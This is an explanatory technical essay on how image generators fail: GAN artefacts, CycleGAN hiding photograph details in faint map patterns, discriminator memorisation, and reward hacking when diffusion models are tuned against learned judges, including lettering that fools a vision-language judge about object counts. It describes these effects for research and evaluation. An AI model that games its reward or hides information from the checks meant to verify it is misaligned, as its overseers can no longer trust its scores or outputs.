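If a map has 4,096 values with a spread of 1 and one of them becomes 100, the spread rises to about 1.9, so normalisation cuts the other values to 54% of their former size. A value of 200 cuts them to about 30%. The generator can therefore control the strength of the other values by adjusting this spike, which shows up as a droplet.

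Two observations support this account. The droplets disappeared when Karras and colleagues removed the normalisation step. In about one image in a thousand, the original StyleGAN failed to form a droplet, and those images were severely corrupted. A droplet may have lowered an image's score from the discriminator, but the image would have scored far worse without one. The droplet is therefore a fault of the architecture, although it looks like a trick to fool the discriminator.

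StyleGAN2 rescaled the network's weights according to the expected spread of values in each map instead of the measured spread, so a spike no longer affected the other values. The droplets disappeared, but FID only moved from 4.40 to 4.39, so a developer tracking FID would not have noticed that a fault in nearly every image was gone.

Later work broadly agrees. *Systematic Analysis and Removal of Circular Artifacts for StyleGAN* (2021) traces the blobs to very large internal values that StyleGAN's architecture promotes. *Separating Content and Style for Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation* (2021) reports the same blobs in a different network with the same kind of normalisation, and removes them by limiting the values that control the normalisation.

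Other well-known GAN artefacts also come from design choices:

- In StyleGAN faces, the teeth could stay aligned with the camera while the head turned. Karras and colleagues blamed progressive growing, a procedure that trains the generator on tiny images first and adds finer layers later.
- Some generators cover their images with a faint checkerboard. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a poor method of enlarging the image between layers, and avoid it by ordinary interpolation.
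- The tutorial shows one batch of images tinted orange and another tinted green. The generator normalised its values over each small batch, and the batch's random fluctuations affected the pictures more than their individual inputs did.

### Hidden signals in CycleGAN

CycleGAN converts one kind of picture into another without matched examples. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 street maps. One generator, $F$, turns photographs into maps, and another, $G$, turns maps into photographs. Two discriminators, one for each kind of picture, judge whether the results look real.

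Training also includes a reconstruction check, meant to make the map show the same place as the photograph. It converts a photograph $x$ into a map and back, then measures the difference from the original, $\|G(F(x))-x\|$, with a corresponding term for maps. Unlike a discriminator, the check uses a fixed formula that isn't learned from examples.

The reconstructions were too good, because they restored details that the maps did not appear to contain. In one photograph, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The map showed that area as solid grey, yet the dots reappeared in exactly the same places in the reconstructed photograph. When Chu and colleagues increased the map's contrast, they found that areas that had looked blank contained a fine pattern absent from a genuine map.

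They tested this pattern by damaging it. Random noise of about three brightness levels out of 256, too faint to notice, changed the reconstruction almost as much as any noise could. Saving the map as a JPEG, a format that discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied gradually across the map had little effect. So most of the information about the photograph was in the faint pattern rather than in the visible roads and buildings.

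The generators could not satisfy the reconstruction check using the visible map alone. Maps leave out roof colours and the positions of trees, so many photographs correspond to the same map. Training adjusted both generators to satisfy the check, and $G$ became steadily more sensitive to faint patterns. By the end of training, Chu and colleagues could add a barely visible signal to almost any map and make $G$ output an aerial photograph of their choice.

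The map discriminator could in principle have learned to reject the pattern. But the generators' training loss combined the discriminators' scores with the reconstruction error, and a pattern this faint probably worsened the scores only slightly while greatly reducing the error. The main fault was in this combined objective, because the reconstruction term rewarded recovering the original pixels whether or not the map showed what was there.

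The warning sign is a reconstruction with details that are missing from the intermediate picture, and a developer can confirm the problem by compressing that picture before converting it back. Neither the loss nor a glance at the maps would reveal it during training. *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) found the same problem in microscope images of cell nuclei and suppressed it by removing the finest detail from the generated images. This also removed real features, such as small spots inside the nuclei, though the paper argues that its task did not need them.

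### Discriminators that learn the training set

In the cases so far, the discriminator's errors were at most part of the cause. But a discriminator can stop judging realism and learn which photographs are in the training set.

Brock and colleagues tested BigGAN's discriminators on real photographs only. The discriminators labelled more than 98% of the training photographs as real, but only 50 to 55% of those in ImageNet's separate validation set, about what random guessing would give. This held whichever method they used to restrain the discriminators. They concluded that the discriminators were memorising the training set.

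The BigGAN paper treats the discriminator's memorisation of training photographs as little cause for worry, on the grounds that the discriminator's job is to pass on a useful signal from the training data, not to recognise new photographs. The generator had not simply memorised the data, since the training images closest to its samples were visibly different. A discriminator can give memorised photographs very high scores and still rank more realistic generated images above less realistic ones, which may be why BigGAN produced good images.

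Memorisation may still have contributed to the instability. Brock and colleagues suggested that it caused the sudden jumps they had measured in the discriminator's weights. In their explanation, once the discriminator is confident and correct about every training photograph, those photographs no longer change it. The generated images then push its scores down until it misclassifies many real photographs, and a large correction follows. Yet a smaller discriminator, or one with random parts switched off during training, gave worse results.

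With less data, memorisation clearly did harm the images. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020), in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, trained StyleGAN2 on subsets of a collection of 70,000 faces. Each run started normally, then FID stopped improving and began to rise, sooner with smaller subsets. The rise began when the discriminator's scores for real and generated images no longer overlapped enough. The slopes the discriminator passed to the generator then depended on only a handful of features, so the generator could produce nonsense in every other respect.

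In this case the warning signs are easy to measure. The researchers set aside some real photographs as a validation set and compared the discriminator's average raw scores for training photographs ($s_t$), validation photographs ($s_v$) and generated images ($s_g$):

$$r_v=\frac{s_t-s_v}{s_t-s_g}$$

If training photographs average 2, generated images −2 and the new photographs −1, then $r_v$ is 3/4. The discriminator's scores for unfamiliar photographs are much closer to its scores for fakes than to its scores for the photographs it trained on. A value of 0 means no overfitting and 1 means complete overfitting. A second measure, $r_t$, needs no photographs held back from training. It counts each training photograph as +1 if its score is positive and −1 if its score is negative, then takes the average. The researchers aimed to keep $r_t$ at 0.6, which means 80% of the training photographs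 score above zero.

They did so by distorting every image the discriminator received, real or generated, with random shifts, rotations and colour changes, and by distorting more often when $r_t$ rose too high. On a set of 1,336 faces from works of art, this lowered FID from 57.3 to 18.2. Shrinking the discriminator generally made results worse and did not prevent overfitting.

Distorting the images shown to the discriminator can introduce new faults in the generator's images, because the discriminator can no longer detect them. If every image is turned by a random multiple of 90 degrees, the discriminator cannot distinguish upright faces from sideways ones, and the generator settles on an orientation at random. If the random rotation applies to only 80% of images, then 40% of the real faces are still upright and 20% are in each of the other three positions. The generator can match those proportions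 only by making upright faces. Karras and colleagues found a similar fault in a rival method that trained the discriminator to ignore small shifts, where the generated faces came out shifted by random amounts.

### Which faults remain in 2025 and 2026

Mode collapse has lasted longest. *One Pass Is Not Enough* (2026) calls it "the central concern with adversarial training" despite years of countermeasures. *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs* (2026) reports severe collapse in a setting chosen to provoke it, with small photographs of ten kinds of object, no image distortions and a strong gradient penalty. In that setting, a comparison GAN made images about as realistic as its rivals' but covered much less of the real variety. With the distortions that GAN developers now commonly use, the paper's remedy made almost no difference to variety.

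Less carefully tuned projects still run into obvious forms of the problem. *Genome-to-Image Translation* (2026) describes a Wasserstein GAN that predicts the appearance of bacterial colonies from the bacteria's DNA. Trained with the adversarial loss alone, it produced only black images, which the paper attributes to a critic that had not yet learned to give useful gradients. Adding a penalty on pixel differences from the real colony fixed this, but the generator then drew the same average colony for every input. An average image keeps the pixel error fairly low, so this second failure came largely from the added penalty. It stopped when the critic was given the genetic information along with the image and could check whether they matched.

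Discriminators also still overfit. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) surveys the methods for coping with small datasets, including the adaptive distortions. Huang and colleagues saw breakdowns, which they link to memorised photographs, when they limited the discriminator's slopes only at real images. In those runs, its slopes at generated images exploded.

Developers who use discriminators to speed up diffusion models take similar precautions. *ImageRAGTurbo* (2026), a one-step text-to-image generator, limits how sharply its discriminator can respond and adds two other losses to stabilise training. Li and colleagues found that a plain transformer discriminator trained much worse than a stabilised one.

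Most of the faults caused by older designs disappeared when developers stopped using those designs. Huang and colleagues' R3GAN doesn't use progressive growing, and it has no normalisation layers, so a spike in one place can't rescale the rest of a feature map. Hidden signals can still appear when developers train two networks together and reward one for recovering the other's input.

GANs became famous for images with wrong counts, but later generators have the same problem, so wrong counts are no longer good evidence against discriminators. The generator in Flow-GRPO uses flow matching, which does not need a discriminator, yet before its reward training it also did poorly on GenEval, which includes counting.

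## Strange images from a fixed judge

A fixed judge's errors don't change during training, so a search for high scores can find them and keep exploiting them. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, showed that such errors are easy to find. They used two image classifiers as judges and produced pictures that are meaningless to people but that the classifiers labelled as familiar objects with more than 99% confidence.

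They did this without training a generator. An evolutionary algorithm kept the highest-scoring image so far for each class, made random changes to one of those images, and replaced the stored image in any class where the new version scored higher. In one set of experiments, the algorithm changed individual pixels, starting from random noise. In another, it changed small formulas that turn a pixel's position into a colour, which tend to produce stripes, symmetry and repeated shapes.

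The first classifier, LeNet, recognises handwritten digits. For each of the ten digits, the pixel method took fewer than 50 rounds to produce static that LeNet labelled as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. The second, AlexNet, had learned 1,000 classes from 1.3 million photographs and was harder to fool. After 20,000 rounds of pixel changes, the median confidence was about 22%, though 45 classes had an image above 99%. The formulas reached a median of 88% after 5,000 rounds, similar to AlexNet's confidence on real photographs.

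Many of these images make some sense once a person knows the label. The "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" has red stitching on white. AlexNet divides its confidence among its 1,000 classes, so an image only needs something that separates one class from the other 999, and the rest of the object can be missing. Many images also repeated the same element, and when Nguyen and colleagues erased some of the copies, the confidence often dropped a little. They concluded that the networks tend to learn local features rather than the overall structure of an object.

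On a website called Picbreeder, people had evolved recognisable pictures from the same kind of formula by choosing the ones they liked. The strangeness therefore came from replacing a person's choice with a classifier's confidence, not from the drawing method.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried adding the fooling images to the training data as a separate class. KDnuggets' *Deep Learning can be easily fooled* (2015) reports that this made AlexNet much harder to fool, but that evolutionary search still found new images that the retrained LeNet labelled with 99.99% confidence. So correcting the errors one search finds doesn't guarantee that the next search will fail.

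### Diffusion models trained too long

A diffusion model already produces realistic pictures when reward training begins, but it can still end up producing static. Black and colleagues report that DDPO, their policy-gradient method, eventually destroyed all meaningful image content on every objective they tried.

Two of those objectives were based on file size. When the reward was for a small file, the generator removed the backgrounds and smoothed whatever remained. When the reward was for a large file, it added sharp edges and fine noise, which compresses badly, until only noise was left. The judge measured file size exactly in both cases, but file size has very little to do with whether the picture shows an animal.

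The vision-language judge, LLaVA, described each picture in words and was misled by text in the pictures. For prompts that asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write something like the number into the picture. One image has the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. LLaVA took the text as evidence of the count. Exploiting this known weakness is called a typographic attack. Garbled lettering was presumably easier for the generator to learn than drawing the right number of animals.

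With the same judge and prompts such as "a bear washing dishes", the pictures came to match their prompts much better, but nearly all also became more like cartoons. Black and colleagues suggest two explanations. Animals doing housework may appear mostly as cartoons in the generator's original training data, or LLaVA may recognise simple cartoons more easily than photographs. Only the second would be a fault in the judge. Comparing LLaVA's scores for a cartoon and a photorealistic picture of the same scene would help to distinguish the two explanations.

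The damage can begin fairly early. Black and colleagues trained a generator on ImageReward and tracked the LAION aesthetic score, which was not used in training. For one of four prompts, "four wolves in the park", the samples still looked good after ImageReward had scored 20,000 images, but the aesthetic score had begun to fall by 25,000. For the paper's main comparisons, the researchers hand-picked the last version of each model saved before it deteriorated, so the sample pictures show these methods at close to their best.

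Clark and colleagues saw the same sequence with DRaFT, their direct-gradient method. When they trained the generator on the LAION predictor, its pictures improved at first and then collapsed into nearly identical high-scoring images. Jena and colleagues derived this outcome for any objective that only maximises the average score. Bears, dogs and mice acquired cat-like textures when an image classifier was the judge. This fits Nguyen and colleagues' finding, because that classifier also relied more on local texture than on shape.

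Judges trained on human preferences produced less bizarre faults. Clark and colleagues found that training against HPS v2 generally made the pictures more colourful and less photorealistic. A generator trained on a weighted mixture of PickScore, HPS v2 and the LAION predictor sometimes filled a picture with detail when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. When a long run used CLIP's measure of how well image and text match as the reward, the score rose while the pictures got worse. In a run that rewarded images for being hard to compress, an octopus ended up with more than eight arms.

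Tuning against the mixture of judges also made the generator better at following the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes", which it did less than half the time before tuning and almost always afterward. A single training run can therefore make pictures more accurate and less natural, and one average score won't separate the two effects.

Some of the rise in a judge's score is also specific to that judge. Training on HPS v2 raised the average HPS v2 score from 0.270 to 0.354, while training on PickScore raised the same score only to 0.287, about a fifth as much. The other four fifths may reflect legitimate differences in taste between the two groups of raters, errors specific to HPS v2, or both.

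A style learned from a judge can spread well beyond the training prompts. Clark and colleagues trained a generator on the names of 45 animals, and the style carried over to other subjects. Black and colleagues saw the same spread with their aesthetic reward, though it was weaker for everyday objects than for new animals.

### One generator and four judges

These early reports describe faults that researchers came across while testing their methods. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, set out to compare judges directly. They trained Janus-Pro, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that builds an image as a sequence of small coded pieces instead of by removing noise. They used the same prompts each time and trained for about 3,000 steps, with four different rewards:

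- HPS, the judge of human preference.
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the things named in the prompt are present.
- ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to decide whether the image matches the prompt.
- HPS and Grounding DINO together.

The researchers tracked eight scores during training, only one or two of which served as the reward in any run. Each generator improved mainly on its own reward and on scores that measure similar things. Training on HPS raised the HPS and aesthetic scores but lowered the scores for getting the right objects in the right arrangement. Training on the detector or on ORM did the opposite. Three broader measures, PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward, did not rise consistently under any reward. The combined reward gave steadier, more moderate gains.

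The HPS run also broke down. Its scores began to collapse shortly after step 1,200, well before the end of training.

The pictures differed in ways that fit the scores. Generators trained on HPS produced images with vibrant backgrounds and over-saturated colours, and adding the detector didn't fix this. Generators trained on the detector or on ORM produced plainer scenes with the object in the middle. These scenes are easy to check against a prompt but less varied.

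Structural artefacts appeared under every reward. Hong and colleagues show impossibly shaped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, overlapping outlines of the same object, and a human body merged with a bear's head. Results were similar for the one-billion-parameter and seven-billion-parameter versions of Janus-Pro.

### An audit of the judges

To find out why none of the rewards removed the artefacts, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair came from the same prompt, but people had marked one as free of artefacts and the other as containing them. The table shows how often each judge scored the clean image higher. The last column counts a tie as half.

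| Judge | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39.6% |
| LAION predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 41.6% |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51.5% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53.5% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56.2% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58.2% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65.3% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 67.6% |
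| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80.2% |

With 202 pairs, random guessing would usually score within seven percentage points of 50%, so HPS and DeQA did no better than guessing. MANIQA and the LAION predictor scored the flawed image higher in about three pairs out of five, which chance is unlikely to explain. Training a generator against either could push it towards artefacts. The researchers matched the pairs only by prompt, so the flawed images may have had some other quality, such as stronger colour, that raised their scores.

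The detector and ORM failed differently, giving both images the same score in about 70% of pairs. When their scores differed, they were right about three times in four. Training against them would put little pressure on the generator in either direction. Their accuracy is close to that of HPS, but HPS ranks one image above the other in every pair and is wrong nearly half the time.

In one pair of images, for a prompt describing a handbag to the left of a toaster, HPS scored the clean image 0.227 and the flawed one 0.290, while ORM scored them 0.60 and 1.0. Training a generator on either judge would therefore favor the flawed image.

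### ArtifactReward

The last judge in the table is Hong and colleagues' own. It asks a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether the image contains unrealistic artefacts. If the model gives the answer "yes" a probability of $p_{\text{yes}}$ and "no" a probability of $p_{\text{no}}$, the reward is

$$R=\frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}$$

The researchers improved only the wording of the question, using about 200 labelled images, and did not train the model further. A program finds images that the model misjudges with the current wording, has a language model analyse the errors and rewrite the question, keeps the versions that work best, and repeats. The final wording lists particular faults, such as irregular lighting and badly blended objects, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles. If the 202 audit pairs included any of the images used to choose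 the wording, the 80% figure is somewhat inflated.

They then added ArtifactReward to each of the four earlier rewards and to T2I-R1, an existing training recipe that combines several judges. In the WISE benchmark, the language model GPT-4o rates images for realism, beauty and consistency with the prompt. These were the realism ratings:

| Reward used in training | 1B alone | 1B with ArtifactReward | 7B alone | 7B with ArtifactReward |
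|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |
| T2I-R1 | 0.495 | 0.558 | 0.593 | 0.645 |

Adding ArtifactReward raised realism in all ten comparisons but often lowered the aesthetic rating. For the smaller model trained on HPS, that rating fell from 0.612 to 0.547, probably because the colours were less exaggerated. WISE's overall score, which gives most weight to consistency, still rose in every case. On a second benchmark, LMM4LMM, the total rose in nine of the ten comparisons and was almost unchanged in the other.

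### Why realism rose without ArtifactReward

In the table, the smaller model's realism rating also went up under every reward, by between 15% and 39%, even without ArtifactReward. If these judges taught the generator to make unrealistic pictures, the rating should have gone down.

The smaller model's poor starting quality may partly explain this. Reward training could have corrected its coarser failures, such as unrecognisable objects, and left the finer ones. The larger model's results fit this explanation. It started at 0.547, and training on HPS or the detector made it worse, though the other three rewards still improved it.

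GPT-4o's rating may also respond to clarity or colour more than to structure. The supplement to *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* evaluates the same models with EvalAlign, which measures how faithfully objects match reality. The smaller model's score hardly changed after training on the existing rewards, from 0.764 to between 0.756 and 0.784, but it scored between 0.876 and 0.930 when trained with ArtifactReward. Training on the existing rewards did not meaningfully raise ArtifactReward's own score either.

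For the smaller model, then, the evidence that the judges failed to remove artefacts is much stronger than the evidence that they created any. The distinction matters because Hong and colleagues define reward hacking as raising a proxy while performance on the true goal gets worse. The larger model trained on HPS fits that definition best. Its aesthetic rating on WISE rose from 0.553 to 0.653, while realism, consistency and the overall score all fell.

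All three benchmarks use models rather than people as raters. ArtifactReward is also built on a vision-language model, so it may miss the same flaws those models miss. A blind comparison by human raters would be stronger evidence that the pictures look more real.

### Preference mode collapse

Hong and colleagues focused on faults within single pictures. A generator can also make good pictures that are too much alike. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) call this preference mode collapse in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*. The generator converges on a narrow range of high-scoring images that share, for example, one style, one kind of face or constant over-exposure.

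To measure it they built DivGenBench, a set of 3,200 prompts that ask for specific and varied things. A quarter of the prompts deal with each of four properties, and each property has its own measure:

- **Faces.** The prompts vary age, ethnicity, gender and features. A face-recognition network turns each face into 512 numbers, and the measure is the average similarity between all pairs of faces. Lower is better.
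- **Style.** The prompts name 27 styles of art. For each generated picture, a program finds the painting in a large collection that is closest in style, then estimates how much of the collection would turn up if the generator made unlimited pictures. Dividing by the same figure for real paintings gives the coverage, so 1 would match real art.
- **Layout.** The prompts ask for two to five objects. A detector draws a box around each one, and a program measures how much the boxes overlap between pictures made from the same prompt. The measure is one minus the average overlap.
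- **Tone.** The prompts ask for different brightness, contrast and saturation. The measure adds up the spread of the three across all the pictures.

Chen and colleagues used several methods to train FLUX.1 [dev], an open generator from the German company Black Forest Labs, against HPS v2.1.

| Generator | HPS v2.1 score | Face similarity | Style coverage | Layout variety | Tonal variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
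| FLUX.1 [dev], original | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |
| DanceGRPO with D²-Align's correction | 0.319 | 0.278 | 0.205 | 0.604 | 0.437 |

Flow-GRPO scored highest with the judge and lost the most variety, with style coverage falling by three quarters and tonal variety by more than half. DanceGRPO ranked second in both score and loss of variety. Both also got worse at following prompts, falling from 66% to about 52% on GenEval. Flow-GRPO had raised another generator to 95% on that test when its reward was based on object counts and positions, so the method's results depended heavily on the choice of judge.

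People noticed the change too. Twenty evaluators compared pictures from five generators, either original or separately trained, and chose the generator whose pictures best reflected the variety the prompts asked for. For tone, they chose the original FLUX 26.7% of the time, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%. Random choice would give each generator 20%.

DivGenBench mostly tests whether a generator can produce variety on request. If every portrait comes out evenly lit even when the prompt asks for shadow, the generator has lost variety and is also not following the prompt. The collapse to a single image would show up in a comparison of pictures made from the same prompt, which only the layout measure makes.

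Adding CLIP's matching score to the reward helped only partly. DanceGRPO's faces became more varied than the original model's, but its style coverage fell further, to 0.108. Rewarding prompt matching doesn't necessarily preserve every kind of variety that prompts can ask for.

### Correcting the judge's bias

Chen and colleagues blame a bias in the judge towards glossy, heavily rendered pictures. In one example, the prompt asked for minimalism, but the generator made an oily, over-rendered image, and the judge, HPS v2.1, scored it highly. When the researchers added the word "realistic" to the prompt they gave the judge, the score dropped.

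Their method, D²-Align, replaces the hand-picked word with a learned correction. Like CLIP, HPS v2.1 scores how closely its representations of the prompt and the image align. D²-Align first freezes the generator and learns a list of numbers, $b$, that shifts the prompt's representation to raise the scores of pictures the original generator already makes. At the strength the researchers used, and ignoring some rescaling, the judge compares each picture with $e+2b$ instead of the prompt's usual representation $e$. The researchers then freeze $b$ and train the generator on the corrected score. This plausibly helps because ordinary pictures already fit the shifted description well, so the generator gains less by adding gloss.

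In the table, D²-Align kept or improved every kind of variety while raising the judge's score. In a separate comparison on 100 ordinary prompts, evaluators again chose among five pictures, and they picked D²-Align's as the best overall 48.2% of the time.

The comparison isn't quite even, though, because the generator was trained for only 20 steps with D²-Align, after 3,000 steps spent learning $b$, but for 300 steps with DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO. A step involves different work in each method, but shorter training could still explain some of the variety that D²-Align preserved. SRPO also had 20 steps and kept most of its variety, but its HPS score fell slightly, so it provides little evidence about what happens when that score rises.

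The last row of the table is better evidence because it keeps DanceGRPO's own settings and changes only the reward. Variety recovered on all four measures, and GenEval rose from 52% to 64%. But the uncorrected HPS score reached only 0.319, compared with 0.361 under the original reward, so the generator had also moved less far towards images that score highly. Comparing this result with ordinary DanceGRPO stopped at 0.319 would show how much of the improvement comes from the correction rather than from optimising less.

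### The "AI look" in released models

Users of commercial generators describe some of the same signs. *the rise of opinionated models* (2025) lists shiny, bright images, waxy skin and too much background blur, and finds them in pictures from Midjourney, Google's Gemini and OpenAI. In mid-2025 Krea, which makes image-generation tools, released a model built to avoid this "AI look". Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, the announcement by Krea's partner, calls the look "oversaturated" and presents the new model as having overcome it. Both companies had a product to promote, but they were also admitting a fault in earlier generators, which makes that part of their account more believable.

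*Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), a set of notes on Krea's write-up, gives Krea's explanation that mixing different aesthetic preferences in the training data produces bland compromises, with simple symmetrical compositions and softened textures. Suppose half of all raters give a grainy film photograph 9 out of 10 and the other half give it 3, while a bold graphic image gets the reverse. Both average 6, so a smooth, pleasant picture that everyone rates 7 beats them, although it is nobody's favourite. Even a judge that predicted average ratings perfectly would steer the generator towards pictures like that.

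If this is right, the AI look can appear even when the judge predicts human choices correctly, so making the judge more accurate on held-out choices might not remove it. To address this, Krea trained on a smaller, carefully chosen set of fewer than a million images that reflected one clear artistic direction.

Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea* describes this last stage of training as intentional mode collapse. The developers first train for broad coverage and then narrow the output to a chosen style. This still makes the images less varied, but it isn't reward hacking, because the developers wanted the result.

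None of this isolates the effect of a reward model. Released generators go through several stages of training, and their developers also filter the data, sometimes with aesthetic predictors, so the waxy skin could come from any of these. Feedbagel's *Krea Releases Open Weights for FLUX.1 to Address AI Image Generation Challenges* shows that Krea linked the problem to proxies in general by quoting Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The controlled runs by Chen and colleagues are firmer evidence that one judge, HPS v2.1, can push a generator towards glossy images that look alike.

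The cruder faults are now less common in leading generators. Lee (2026) writes in *Krea 2 Technical Report* that current diffusion and flow-matching models can produce sharp photorealism and stable structure, and attributes this partly to later-stage training.

### Visible signs and the judges behind them

A developer who knows which judge a generator was trained against can look for particular faults. The table lists the signs that researchers and developers have reported. Several have more than one possible cause, so a sign alone does not show that the judge is at fault, but it is a reason to check how the judge scores such pictures.

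| Visible sign | Judge or reward | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated fragments or patterns with no whole object | Image classifier | Nguyen and colleagues |
| An animal with its own shape but another animal's texture | Image classifier | Clark and colleagues |
| Lettering that names the right number beside the wrong number of animals | Vision-language model that describes the picture | Black and colleagues |
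| Cartoon style that the prompt didn't ask for | The same model, or the generator's earlier training data | Black and colleagues |
| Missing backgrounds and smoothed surfaces | Small file size | Black and colleagues |
| Fine noise, sharp edges, extra limbs | Large file size or poor compressibility | Black and colleagues; Clark and colleagues |
| Drawings in place of natural-looking pictures, then nearly identical images | LAION aesthetic predictor | Black and colleagues; Clark and colleagues |
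| Rich detail where the prompt asks for a simple drawing | PickScore, HPS v2 and the LAION predictor combined | Clark and colleagues |
| Over-saturated colour and vivid backgrounds | HPS | Hong and colleagues |
| Glossy surfaces, similar faces, the same lighting whatever the prompt | HPS v2.1 | Chen and colleagues |
| Plain scenes with one central object, sometimes duplicated | Object detector or prompt-match judge | Hong and colleagues |
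| Impossible shapes, duplicated limbs, merged bodies | All four rewards tested on Janus-Pro | Hong and colleagues |
| Soft textures and simple symmetrical compositions | Possibly averaged human preferences | *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* |

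## Checking that the images are realistic, varied and new

It makes sense to check realism first, then variety, then novelty. Random static is varied and new, so the later tests mean little until individual images look real. Every check should use randomly chosen outputs, not a developer's favourites. A generator that just returned its training photographs at random would do very well on most of these tests.

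### Asking people

*HYPE* (Zhou, Gordon and colleagues, 2019) set out a standard procedure for testing whether people can tell generated images from real ones. Paid evaluators see images one at a time, half of them real and half generated, and label each as real or fake. To qualify, they must correctly label at least 65% of each kind in a practice set.

In the timed version, each image appears briefly, starting at half a second. The exposure gets shorter while the evaluator keeps answering correctly and longer after mistakes, until it settles near the shortest time at which that person is right about three times in four. In the untimed version, evaluators look at 100 images for as long as they like, and the score is the share they get wrong. A score of 50% means they did no better than guessing.

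The table shows the results for four GANs trained on small pictures of celebrities, along with each one's FID (lower is better).

| Generator | Exposure needed | Untimed error | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN | 439 ms | 50.7% | 131.7 |
| Progressive GAN | 364 ms | 40.3% | 2.5 |
| BEGAN | about 100 ms | 10.0% | 67.7 |
| WGAN-GP | about 100 ms | 3.8% | 43.6 |

The two versions agree on the ranking, but the timed one cannot separate the two weakest generators because it can't show images for less than 100 milliseconds. With 30 evaluators, the timed test cost Zhou and colleagues about $360 per generator and took each person an hour, while the untimed one cost about $60 and took ten minutes.

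StyleGAN's 50.7% applies only to pictures 64 pixels wide. On faces 1,024 pixels wide, where faults are easier to see, the error rate was 27.6%. That figure depended on truncation, a setting that keeps the generator's inputs close to their average, which makes the pictures cleaner but less varied. Without truncation, the error rate fell to 19.0%, while FID improved from 13.8 to 4.4. A developer could therefore do better on the human test by giving up variety.

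The test can miss a severe lack of variety. Each evaluator sees 50 generated images, so if a generator could make only 5,000 different faces, about one in five evaluators would see a repeat. The test also cannot detect copying, because its real images come from the training set. If the generator copied training images, evaluators could only guess which images were real.

### Can people still tell?

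In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026), Guo, Jia and colleagues tested 524 people on faces from five generators. Before any training, people who saw one image at a time were right about 57% of the time for StyleGAN2, 65% for StyleGAN3 and 72% for GRAM-HD, a GAN from 2023. They did better on the two newer systems, scoring 78% for the image generator in OpenAI's GPT-5 interface and 89% for Stable Diffusion 3.5. Guo and colleagues attribute this to an "overly perfect" style, which they found in more than half of the images from both newer systems.

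The comparison favours the GANs, though, because the real photographs came from FFHQ, the usual training set for high-resolution face GANs. Those GANs had learned to imitate that collection, while the two newer systems worked from text prompts. The results therefore partly measure how closely a generator matches FFHQ's style, and a picture can look like a photograph without matching that style.

A short lesson on the faults typical of GPT-5's images raised evaluators' accuracy on them from 82% to 94%, but a general lesson covering all five generators lowered accuracy on Stable Diffusion 3.5 from 88% to 81%. A test with unprepared evaluators can make a generator's images seem more realistic than they would to people who know its typical faults.

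Other recent results vary widely:

- *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that people correctly identified 80% of portraits from ChatGPT-4o and 89% of those from Google's Imagen 3.
- *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) reports an overall accuracy of 69% on everyday scenes and 60% on more specialised ones.
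- Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, found an accuracy of only 54% on 120 images.

Pavão chose difficult cases, including carefully selected Midjourney pictures, so the 54% describes Midjourney's best output rather than its typical output. The choice of images probably explains much of the spread in these studies' results. None of them gives a general answer for the generators of late 2026, so a developer has to run the test on the generator in question.

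### The Inception Score

Human tests are too slow to repeat after every change, so developers also compute automatic scores. The Inception Score uses Inception v3, a classifier that divides its confidence among the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. If $p(y\mid x)$ is its set of probabilities for image $x$, and $p(y)$ is the average of these over all the generated images, the score is

$$\mathrm{IS}=\exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\big]\Big)$$

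The score is high when the classifier gives each image a high probability of belonging to one class and the images fall into many classes. Suppose there were only two classes, cats and dogs. A generator that made unmistakable cats half the time and unmistakable dogs the other half would score 2, the maximum. If the classifier gave each image only a 90% probability of belonging to its class, the score would be 1.44. A generator that made only cats would score 1, the minimum, as would one whose images all looked half cat and half dog.

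The maximum score with 1,000 classes is 1,000, and a generator could reach it by repeating a single picture per class. The formula also doesn't use real photographs, so it doesn't require the images to resemble them.

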